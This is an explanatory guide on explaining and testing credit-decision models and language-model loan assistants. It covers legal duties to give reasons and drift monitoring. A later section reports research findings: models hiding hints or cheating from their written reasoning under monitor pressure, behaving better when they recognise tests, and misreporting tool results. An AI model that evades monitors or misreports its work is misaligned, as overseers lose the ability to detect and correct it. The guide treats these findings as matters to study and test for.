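> We have declined your application for a personal loan, mainly because you missed 2 payments in the past 12 months and your monthly debt repayments are high compared with your income (45%, or $1,800 of $4,000). If you send us evidence that any of these figures is wrong, we will review the decision.

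This version passes. § 1002.9 does not require the figures or the offer of a review, but they let the applicant spot and challenge a mistake. The full notice would also need the lender's name and address, the standard ECOA statement about discrimination, the name of the agency that enforces the law, and the credit bureau's details.

A notice for the same applicant that fails might read:

> We have declined your application because it did not reach our minimum score. The main factors were:
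>
> 1. How much of your credit-card limits you use.
> 2. How long you have lived at your current address.

The opening sentence gives a reason that is insufficient under the regulation, and both principal reasons are missing. Card utilisation raised the predicted risk, but it contributed least. The model doesn't use length of residence, so that line probably came from a generic checklist.

Finally, a second person who hasn't seen the notice should try to reproduce it from the stored application, model version, comparison sample and code table. The notice passes if both versions contain the same reasons and figures in the same order. When testing a batch of notices, the lender should include difficult cases, such as applications that the model passed but an officer refused, and applications whose top two reasons for refusal are nearly tied. The order of nearly tied reasons may change between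 runs, so the lender's policy should state how to handle this. The reviewer should also check that each notice went out within 30 days.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European rights cover far more than credit decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision about them. The right applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated processing and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

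On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what "meaningful" requires. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too low. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

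The court held that the company must explain how it actually reached the result, clearly enough for the customer to see which personal data it used and how. The company can't meet this duty by handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation. The judges suggested that the company might explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

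A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A lender that uses a vendor's model therefore can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing the vendor's confidentiality. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender gives it a determining role. The bureau may then have to provide the explanation.

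The passing notice above might not be enough in Europe, because it leaves out one of the model's inputs. A fuller answer would list all three inputs and where the data came from, describe the 20% cutoff, and say that the predicted risk would have been 19% if the debt ratio had been 33% and everything else had stayed the same.

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied to credit assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data. Having an officer approve each consumer credit decision to avoid the GDPR right therefore no longer helps a lender much. According to SmarterArticles, the consumer can request human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

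### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, recruiting staff and pricing life and health insurance. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

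The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the postponed uses. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that provisions without their own dates still apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, Article 86 already applies.

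A lender could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, so no system can legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The applicant's reading seems somewhat stronger, because lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name and didn't. A lender that already has to answer requests under the Consumer Credit Directive would gain little by waiting for the dispute to be settled. The dispute matters more to employers, because the directive doesn't cover them.

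### Colorado's disclosure of data

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct inaccuracies. An applicant could then see, for example, that the lender had recorded their debt ratio as 450%. If a model uses hundreds of inputs, a complete list could make the ones that mattered hard to find, so applicants would still need the principal reasons that federal law requires.

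| Law | When a person can use it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | After a lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | After a solely automated decision with serious effects | An account of which personal data the company used and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | When a credit assessment involves automated processing | An explanation, human intervention and a review |
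| AI Act, Article 86 | After a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado's amended law | After a bank uses AI to deny a loan or account, from 2027 | The data used and a way to correct it |

### Enforcement in the United States

States can act even when federal agencies are less active. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its use of AI in lending. The allegations included inadequate testing of its models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and problems with the reasons in its refusal notices. Earnest settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The case shows why a lender should test its notices and models together, since one investigation can cover both.

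At the federal level, the OCC issued a framework in 2026 for supervising banks' use of AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports criticism from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Better Markets argues that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than the guarantee, because Regulation B already requires most of what the guarantee would cover, but a bank can break that rule for years if nobody compares its notices with its model.

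In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI developers struggle to make their models explainable and replicable, and called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending (Reuters, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). PYMNTS highlights a warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The speech creates no new duty, but replicability is a useful standard for notices, and the second-person check is an easy way to test it.

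### Whether reasons help people contest decisions

Several papers published in 2026 question whether technical explanations serve the purpose of these laws. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. It also reports that a legal scholar in Poland argues that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction". According to the same article, three researchers in Germany showed that people cannot use the most popular methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong, because of the mathematics behind those methods.

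The mathematical point is correct. In the invented case, the SHAP values would be the same if the applicant's true chance of default were 12% instead of the predicted 30%, because the calculation doesn't use the true chance.

People can often contest a decision without knowing what the right prediction would have been. An applicant who reads "you missed 2 payments" can dispute this if they missed none, or explain that a bank processed a transfer late. Either way, they know from the reason which evidence to send. The reason helps only if someone at the lender has the authority to change the decision, and Regulation B doesn't require a lender to reconsider. The European directive does give consumers a right to a review, which may matter more than the quality of the explanation.

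Reasons are much weaker evidence of discrimination. The applicant's notice would look the same whether the lender treated every ethnic group alike or rejected one far more often, because this kind of discrimination shows up only when many decisions are compared. Bordt and colleagues' objection also applies here, since a lender that expects a dispute can choose whichever defensible explanation is hardest to challenge. Regulators and auditors with access to the records can investigate this better than any single applicant.

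The "regulatory fiction" charge also leaves out the effect of these duties on lenders. A lender that must give accurate reasons for every refusal has to find out what its model relies on, and it may choose a simpler model to make that easier. Applicants could benefit from this even if they never read their refusal letters.

These arguments don't establish how often better reasons lead to a corrected decision, but a lender could measure it. It could randomly send half of its declined applicants a notice that names only the factors, and the other half a notice that also gives the figures and offers a review. It could then compare the share of applicants in each group for whom it found and corrected an error. This would be a better measure than the number of complaints, since a clear notice might prevent pointless complaints.

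## Assessing language models and AI agents

The invented lender's model for predicting default has only three inputs, and software can measure the effect of each, so a refusal notice can name missed payments as a reason. Many organisations now also use language models, which read whole documents and write prose, and AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching records or sending email.

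Suppose the lender adds a loan-file assistant that runs on a vendor's language model. It reads an applicant's payslip, credit report and application form together with the lending policy, then writes a short memo for the loan officer. Under the policy, a senior officer must review any application with a debt-to-income ratio above 40%. For the applicant who earns $4,000 a month and repays $1,800, the memo should recommend a referral because the ratio is 45%. The assistant can also search the file and email the applicant to ask for a missing document.

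### Why attribution over named inputs does not carry over

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A loan file might contain 20,000 of them, and few mean much alone. The token "4,000" could be an income on one page and a card limit on another. A loan officer would learn nothing useful from an attribution that put this token's contribution to a referral at 3%.

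The output is also harder to define. The default model produces one number, but a language model writes its answer y one token at a time, and each token depends on the file x and on everything the model has written so far:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the memo discusses debt first and recommends a referral at the end, the word "refer" may depend mostly on the model's own sentence about debt. An analyst would then have to explain why the model wrote that sentence too. If the recommendation comes first, the reason written after it cannot have influenced it.

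Cost is another obstacle, because KernelSHAP has to run the model again for every altered copy of the file. Even 500 runs would mean sending about 10 million tokens to the vendor to explain one memo.

Attribution still works if the lender treats each document as a single input. A payslip, credit report and application form give eight combinations to test. The lender can run each combination 20 times, record the share of runs that recommend a referral, and apply Shapley's formula to the eight shares. Those 160 runs would show how much each document affected the recommendation, but not which facts in the document were responsible.

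### What an organisation with only paid access can examine

The lender sends text to the vendor and gets text back, which limits what it can investigate:

| The lender can | The lender usually cannot |
|---|---|
| Change the file and compare the answers | See the model's weights or internal activity |
| Repeat the same request | Inspect the training data |
| Check each claim against the documents | Read the full reasoning, where the vendor returns only a summary |
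| Record every tool its agent uses and every result | Rule out unannounced changes on the vendor's servers |

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also see the model's weights, gradients and internal activity. It still rarely gets the training data, and it needs specialists to interpret the rest.

### What supervisors expect

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its controls on tools the guidance does not cover. American banks therefore have to design their own tests for these systems. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance did not fit language models but objects that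 the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems and who challenges the results.

The exclusion may also cover less than it seems to. The guidance presumably applies to the neural network that sorts the lender's post, because it reads text but does not generate any. The loan-file assistant is outside the scope. But if the lender feeds an income figure that the assistant extracted into the default model, which is within the scope, it would still have to test the extraction, because the agencies count the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk.

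Singapore has taken the opposite approach. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They take effect a year later, and firms have until October 2028 to meet the last two sections, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). *Singapore*, Rajula Rajah's note on the earlier draft, specifically mentions generative AI and AI agents. MAS expects firms to manage AI risks throughout a system's life (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Firms also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026), so the invented lender could not pass responsibility for the memo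 to its vendor.

The guidelines are based on principles, so firms still have to choose their tests. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. A white paper it published with financial firms in July 2026 proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have tried the checkpoints in areas such as payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

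Other supervisors have raised concerns that apply directly to language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 warning from the Swiss supervisor FINMA that people cannot critically assess AI results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. They also cite international guidance that an insurer's AI system should fail safely or pass the case to a person when it cannot give enough confidence under unexpected conditions.

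### Four tests that need no access to the model's internals

The lender sets its scoring rules before running any tests. The pass marks are invented.

| Test | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | Share of runs that give a file's most common recommendation and main reason | 95% on average, and at least 80% for every file |
| Change one fact | Share of edited files for which the recommendation and the reason are both correct | 95% for each kind of edit |
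| Check the citations | Share of memos in which a cited passage supports every claim that the recommendation depends on | 98% |
| Reconstruct an action | Share of an agent's actions for which the log answers five set questions | 100% |

#### Repeating the same request

The tester runs 100 past files 20 times each, with the same settings and a fresh session every time, and records the recommendation and the main reason.

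Language models usually pick each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests from different users in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the order of the arithmetic. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token scores highest.

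Suppose 98% of the assistant's 2,000 runs give the most common recommendation for their file, and 96% also give the most common main reason. The average passes, but four files score below 80%, all with debt ratios within one percentage point of the 40% limit. The assistant is apparently making small arithmetic errors. The lender can fix this by having ordinary software calculate the ratio and compare it with the limit, so that the language model only has to find the two figures.

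An assistant that gives the same recommendation in 20 runs may still give a different one in later runs. If it gave a different recommendation 14% of the time, a test of 20 runs would miss this variation about one time in 20.

#### Changing one fact

1. Choose a fact and write down what the recommendation and reason should be after the change.
2. Change the fact everywhere it appears in the file.
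3. Run the edited file in a fresh session.
4. Score the recommendation and the reason separately, then count the files where both are correct.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the tester changes the income on the payslip but not on the application form, the two documents conflict, and a good assistant should flag that.

For the applicant with the 45% ratio, the lender makes three edits:

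| Edit | Correct recommendation | Correct reason |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from $4,000 to $5,000 | No referral | The ratio is 36%, within the limit |
| Income rises from $4,000 to $4,200 | Referral | The ratio is 43%, above the limit |
| The applicant has a different first name | Referral | The ratio is 45%, above the limit |

The lender makes equivalent edits to all 100 files. Suppose the assistant gets both parts right in 96 files after the first kind of edit, but in only 89 after the second. In most of the 11 failures, it correctly recommends a referral but states the wrong ratio. A test of the recommendations alone would have missed these errors.

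Changing the first name reverses the recommendation in three of the 100 files, and none of the three memos mentions the name. The reversals could be due to discrimination or chance. The repeated runs showed that about 2% of recommendations differ by chance, and at that rate three or more reversals in 100 files would happen about a third of the time. The lender should repeat the test on a much larger set. A reversal rate of 3% in 2,000 files would be unlikely to occur by chance.

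An easier version of the test is to ask a model the same question in opposite ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was larger than Y and then whether Y was larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Both models are now old, but the lender can run the same check by asking whether a ratio is "above the limit" and then whether it is "within the limit".

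#### Checking citations

The tester splits each memo into single claims, opens the cited page, and decides whether it supports the claim. The checker should not rely on general knowledge, because a claim can be true even though the cited page does not support it. Suppose one memo contains four claims:

| Claim | Citation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Income is $4,000 a month | Payslip, page 1 | Supported |
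| Repayments are $1,800 a month | Credit report, page 3 | Supported |
| The applicant has had the same job for three years | Payslip, page 1 | The page names the employer but gives no start date |
| The policy requires a referral above 40% | None | True, but uncited |

Two of the three citations support their claims, and two of the four claims have support. The lender should record both figures, since an assistant could get a perfect score on the first by citing only the easiest claims. This memo fails because its recommendation depends on the uncited policy limit. The claim about the job is a worse error in itself, but the recommendation does not depend on it.

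The two figures can differ a lot. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, checked four early AI search engines by hand. About 75% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to, but citations fully supported only about 52% of sentences. Current systems may do much better, but the lender would need to measure its own assistant.

Using a second language model as the checker saves time, but the lender should first compare the model's verdicts with a person's on a few hundred claims, including some that the tester has deliberately made false.

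A claim that the cited page supports may still have come from somewhere else. The model could produce "40%" from other lenders' policies in its training data and then cite the right page. To check, the tester changes the limit in the policy to 38% and runs the file again. If the memo still gives 40%, the model did not take the figure from the page it cites.

#### Reconstructing an agent's action

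Suppose the assistant emails an applicant to ask for a payslip that is already in the file. A reviewer who did not work on the case gets the log and tries to answer five questions:

1. What did the agent do?
2. What information did it have at that moment?
3. Which model version and instructions was it using?
4. Which permission covered the action?
5. Who or what approved it?

If the log cannot answer one of them, the action fails. Here the log records the model version, the instructions and these events:

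| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:01 | A loan officer asks the assistant to check the file |
| 09:14:03 | The assistant searches the file for "payslip" and gets no results |
| 09:14:06 | A checkpoint confirms that the assistant may request documents, and approves the email automatically |
| 09:14:07 | The assistant sends the email |

The reviewer can answer all five questions from the log, but can't establish the cause from it. In its note, the assistant gives the reason as "the file was incomplete", which is false. The reviewer finds the payslip stored under the name "earnings statement" and suspects the search tool.

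To test this, the lender replays the case from 09:14:03 in a copy of the system that cannot send real emails. The assistant tries to send the request in 19 of 20 replays. The reviewer then replaces the empty search result with the actual payslip and runs another 20 replays, and the assistant sends no requests. The empty result therefore caused the email, and the lender should repair the search tool. A replay requires the stored tool results and the same model version, which the vendor may eventually withdraw.

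Reconstruction is harder when several agents work together, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The American Banker column cites a finding by the software company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Attaching the same case number to every agent's log entries would at least let a reviewer trace an error to the agent that introduced it.

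### Whether a model's written reasoning shows what drove its answer

The lender still needs replays even though it can ask the assistant for its reasons. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

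Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be accurate because the model can use what it has written. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint was probably the cause, so an accurate account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so a long explanation is not a sign of an honest one.

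The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. In the paper's experiments, models could learn to hide their intentions in such tasks, but only with substantial help. For the lender, this suggests that a written calculation across several documents is better evidence than a one-line reason for a simple judgement.

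Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Google saw the same effect when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

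According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of their decline.

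If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

Google's run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often Gemini 4 hides a shortcut. But the mistake is easy to make, and a customer could not notice it from the text. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

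A suspicious statement in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one isn't evidence that nothing is wrong. If the loan-file assistant's reasoning mentions an applicant's nationality, the lender should find out why. Even if it mentions only debt, the lender still needs to test whether changing the nationality in the file changes the recommendation. The lender should also test the reasoning this way before copying it into a refusal notice as the reason for a decision.

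A firm that trains a model further on its own cases could repeat Google's mistake. If it rewards the model for good memos, the software or staff scoring them should see the memo but not the reasoning. A firm that buys a finished model can ask the vendor whether training ever penalised or rewarded the written reasoning.

### What developers can see inside a model

A language model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers, which developers can record and change. They use three main methods to interpret these numbers.

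**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the model's internal activity h:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A developer collects examples with and without the property, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits the weights w and the constant b to separate them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in the tests, but the researchers judged them insufficient as a robust defence. Probes can also pick up something that accompanies deception in the examples rather than deception itself, just as the chest X-ray models picked up the letters on the images.

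**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe finds only what the developer already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into a large set of learned patterns, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero, so that a person has only a few to interpret for each token. The developer then reads the texts that activate a feature most and labels it, for example "Golden Gate Bridge".

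Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but found that the set was incomplete. The model could name all of London's boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them. A developer who finds no feature for nationality therefore cannot conclude that the model does not use nationality. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, and gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

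An **attribution graph** shows how features affect one another as a model produces a particular output. Developers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and remove the weakest links. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone because the researchers made it in the original model.

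Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model does not reproduce the original perfectly, and the graphs do not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to. Each graph is a local explanation, covering a single prompt, and takes an expert a long time to check.

### How developers use these methods before release

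Developers report safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A model may behave well in these tests because it recognises them, and testing its outputs alone cannot settle whether it does. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (September 2025), researchers looked for internal patterns linked to recognising artificial situations, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests.

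Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) applies the methods to individual failures. In some cases the model called a tool, got an unexpected result, and reported the result it had expected instead. Attribution graphs suggested that the reported answer came from the model's own earlier calculation, not from the tool. The same failure in the loan-file assistant would produce a memo with a figure that isn't in the file. The citation test can catch this without access to the model's internals, although it can't show where the figure came from.

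A system card gives a lender limited evidence about its own assistant, because developers mostly investigate deception, sabotage and other dangerous behaviour, using their own test cases. Even if the card reports no hidden deception, the assistant may still misread payslips or be influenced by applicants' names. The lender could ask its vendor to examine the model's internals for a few of the assistant's unexplained failures, but most vendors have little reason to do this for a small customer.

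## Monitoring explanations after deployment

A validation report describes a model and its applicants at one point in time. If the invented lender starts advertising to people with more debt, or a credit bureau changes the format of its data, the explanations the validator approved may no longer describe how the default model produces its predictions. The lender therefore has to repeat some of the tests on a schedule and keep enough information about each decision to do so.

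### What to store and which cases to sample

For the applicant with the 30% predicted risk, the record might contain:

| Stored item | Example |
|---|---|
| Case number and time | 48213, 3 March, 10:42 |
| Inputs as the model received them, with sources | 2 missed payments and 60% card utilisation (credit bureau); 45% debt ratio (payslip and credit bureau) |
| Versions | Default model 1.3; lending policy 7, with the 20% cutoff |
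| Result | 30% predicted risk; declined; no officer override |
| Attributions | Missed payments 0.12, debt ratio 0.08, card utilisation 0.04 |
| Explanation settings | TreeSHAP, independent version; comparison sample 5; software version |
| Notice | The reason codes and the text as sent |
| Later events | Complaint, correction or repayment record |

The lender needs to save the inputs the model actually received, because a later correction to its main customer database could overwrite the 450% debt ratio that caused a refusal. The case number lets staff add the outcome later, perhaps after a year, once they know whether an approved applicant repaid. These records are sensitive, so the lender needs to limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

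The lender already calculates attributions for each refusal notice. It can't monitor the model with those alone, because a change in who gets refused could look like a change in the model. So each week it draws 500 applications at random, approved or not, and averages the size of each input's contribution. Staff also read about 50 others, chosen because the applicant was close to the cutoff, an officer overrode the model, or the applicant complained. The lender leaves these out of the averages because they aren't typical.

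A smaller random sample would produce false alarms. Suppose missed payments contribute 0.01 more than the debt ratio on average, and this gap varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.07. With 100 cases, chance alone would reverse the ranking of the two inputs in about one week in 13. With 500 cases, it would do so less than once in 1,000 weeks.

### How attribution drift differs from other drift

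Attribution drift is a change over time in which inputs drive a deployed model's outputs. Data drift is a change in the inputs themselves, and accuracy drift is a change in how well the predictions match what later happens. Any of them can occur without the others, as these invented cases show:

| What happens | Input data | Attributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising attracts applicants with more debt | Change | Change | May hold |
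| An input that the model hardly uses shifts | Change | Hardly change | Holds |
| High debt and high card use start to occur together more often | Each input looks the same by itself | May change | May hold |
| A monthly refit switches the model to a near-duplicate input | No change | Change | Holds |
| Interest rates rise, and the same debt ratio becomes riskier | No change | No change | Falls |

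The last row shows the most serious limitation. The model treats applicants exactly as before, so its attributions stay the same while its predictions become wrong. Attribution monitoring therefore can't replace comparing predictions with real outcomes.

The advantage of monitoring attributions is speed. Google Cloud reports that the true outcome in credit lending or fraud detection may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction, and that Google's engineers watch input distributions and attributions in the meantime. A lender can calculate both in the week of the decision, including for applicants it declined.

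### Amazon's ranking score

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, monitors attributions with a service called SageMaker Clarify. It compares the order of the inputs in live data with their order in a baseline, using a score borrowed from search engines called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = [Σ a(live input at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(baseline input at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)]

Here, a is an input's importance in the baseline. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.50. The score is 1 if the live order matches the baseline order.

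Suppose the lender's baseline importances are 0.06 for missed payments (M), 0.05 for the debt ratio (D) and 0.02 for card utilisation (U). The baseline sum is 0.06 + 0.63 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.02, or about 0.1015.

| Live order | Weighted sum | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| M, D, U | 0.1015 | 1.00 |
| D, M, U | 0.0979 | 0.96 |
| D, U, M | 0.0926 | 0.91 |
| U, D, M | 0.0815 | 0.80 |

According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, Clarify automatically raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90. In the documentation's example, a college admissions model scores 0.69 when its three inputs reverse their order of importance.

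For the lender, 0.90 is a poor threshold because missed payments could fall from first place to last, as in the third row, without triggering an alert. With these importances, the score falls below 0.90 only when card utilisation is ranked first.

The formula also uses only the order of the inputs from the live data. If the debt ratio's average contribution fell from 0.05 to 0.021, it would still rank second and the score would still be 1. If the lender ignores the signs of contributions when averaging them, it could also miss a refit after which heavy debt lowers predicted risk. The lender therefore adds two rules of its own. It investigates when any input's average contribution changes by more than a third, or when the share of applicants for whom an input raises predicted risk changes by more than ten percentage points.

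### Google's measures, and the end of both services

Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes how Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, checks for skew, a difference between live attributions and those in the training data, and drift, a change in live attributions over time. The service runs every 24 hours by default and can run every hour.

A lender needs both comparisons. If the contribution of missed payments shrank by 5% a month, comparing each month only with the one before would never trigger the lender's one-third rule, even though the contribution would have fallen by almost half after a year.

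For the inputs themselves, Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists two distance measures. For categories, such as type of employment, Google offers the largest change in any category's share. For numbers it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which divides the values into intervals and compares the share of cases in each:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

The baseline share is p, the live share is q, and m is their average. Suppose 50% of the lender's applicants used to have low debt ratios, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The divergence is about 0.025. Google's default alert level is 0.3, so the lender would get no alert about a shift that most credit managers would want to know about. The lender can set a lower level for each input.

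Both companies are winding these services down. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, although existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises running the open-source SHAP library on a schedule instead. On 16 March 2027, Google Cloud will shut down Vertex Explainable AI, which its attribution monitoring relies on. It also suggests open-source SHAP or LIME as replacements.

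AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes open-source replacement pipelines, one of which by default alerts only when more than 30% of a model's inputs drift. In a model with 30 inputs, nine could drift without an alert, including the most important one. Before moving to a new tool, an organisation should export its old attributions and baselines, since it may need them to answer a complaint about a past decision.

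### Investigating an alert

Suppose that one Monday the average contribution of missed payments has dropped from 0.06 to 0.01, while the other two inputs are unchanged. The live order is D, U, M, so the NDCG is 0.91 and Amazon's rule would not trigger, but the lender's one-third rule does. Applicants may really be missing fewer payments, the data feed may have broken, or someone may have changed the comparison group. Four checks usually tell these apart:

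| Check | Changed comparison group | Broken data feed | Real change in customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain 200 stored applications again | Attributions change, predictions don't | No change | No change |
| Average prediction for the comparison group | Usually changes | No change | No change |
| Plot the input's raw values by hour | No change | Sudden jump, often to a single value | Usually gradual, or starts with a known event |
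| Compare 20 logged values with the source documents | They match | They differ | They match |

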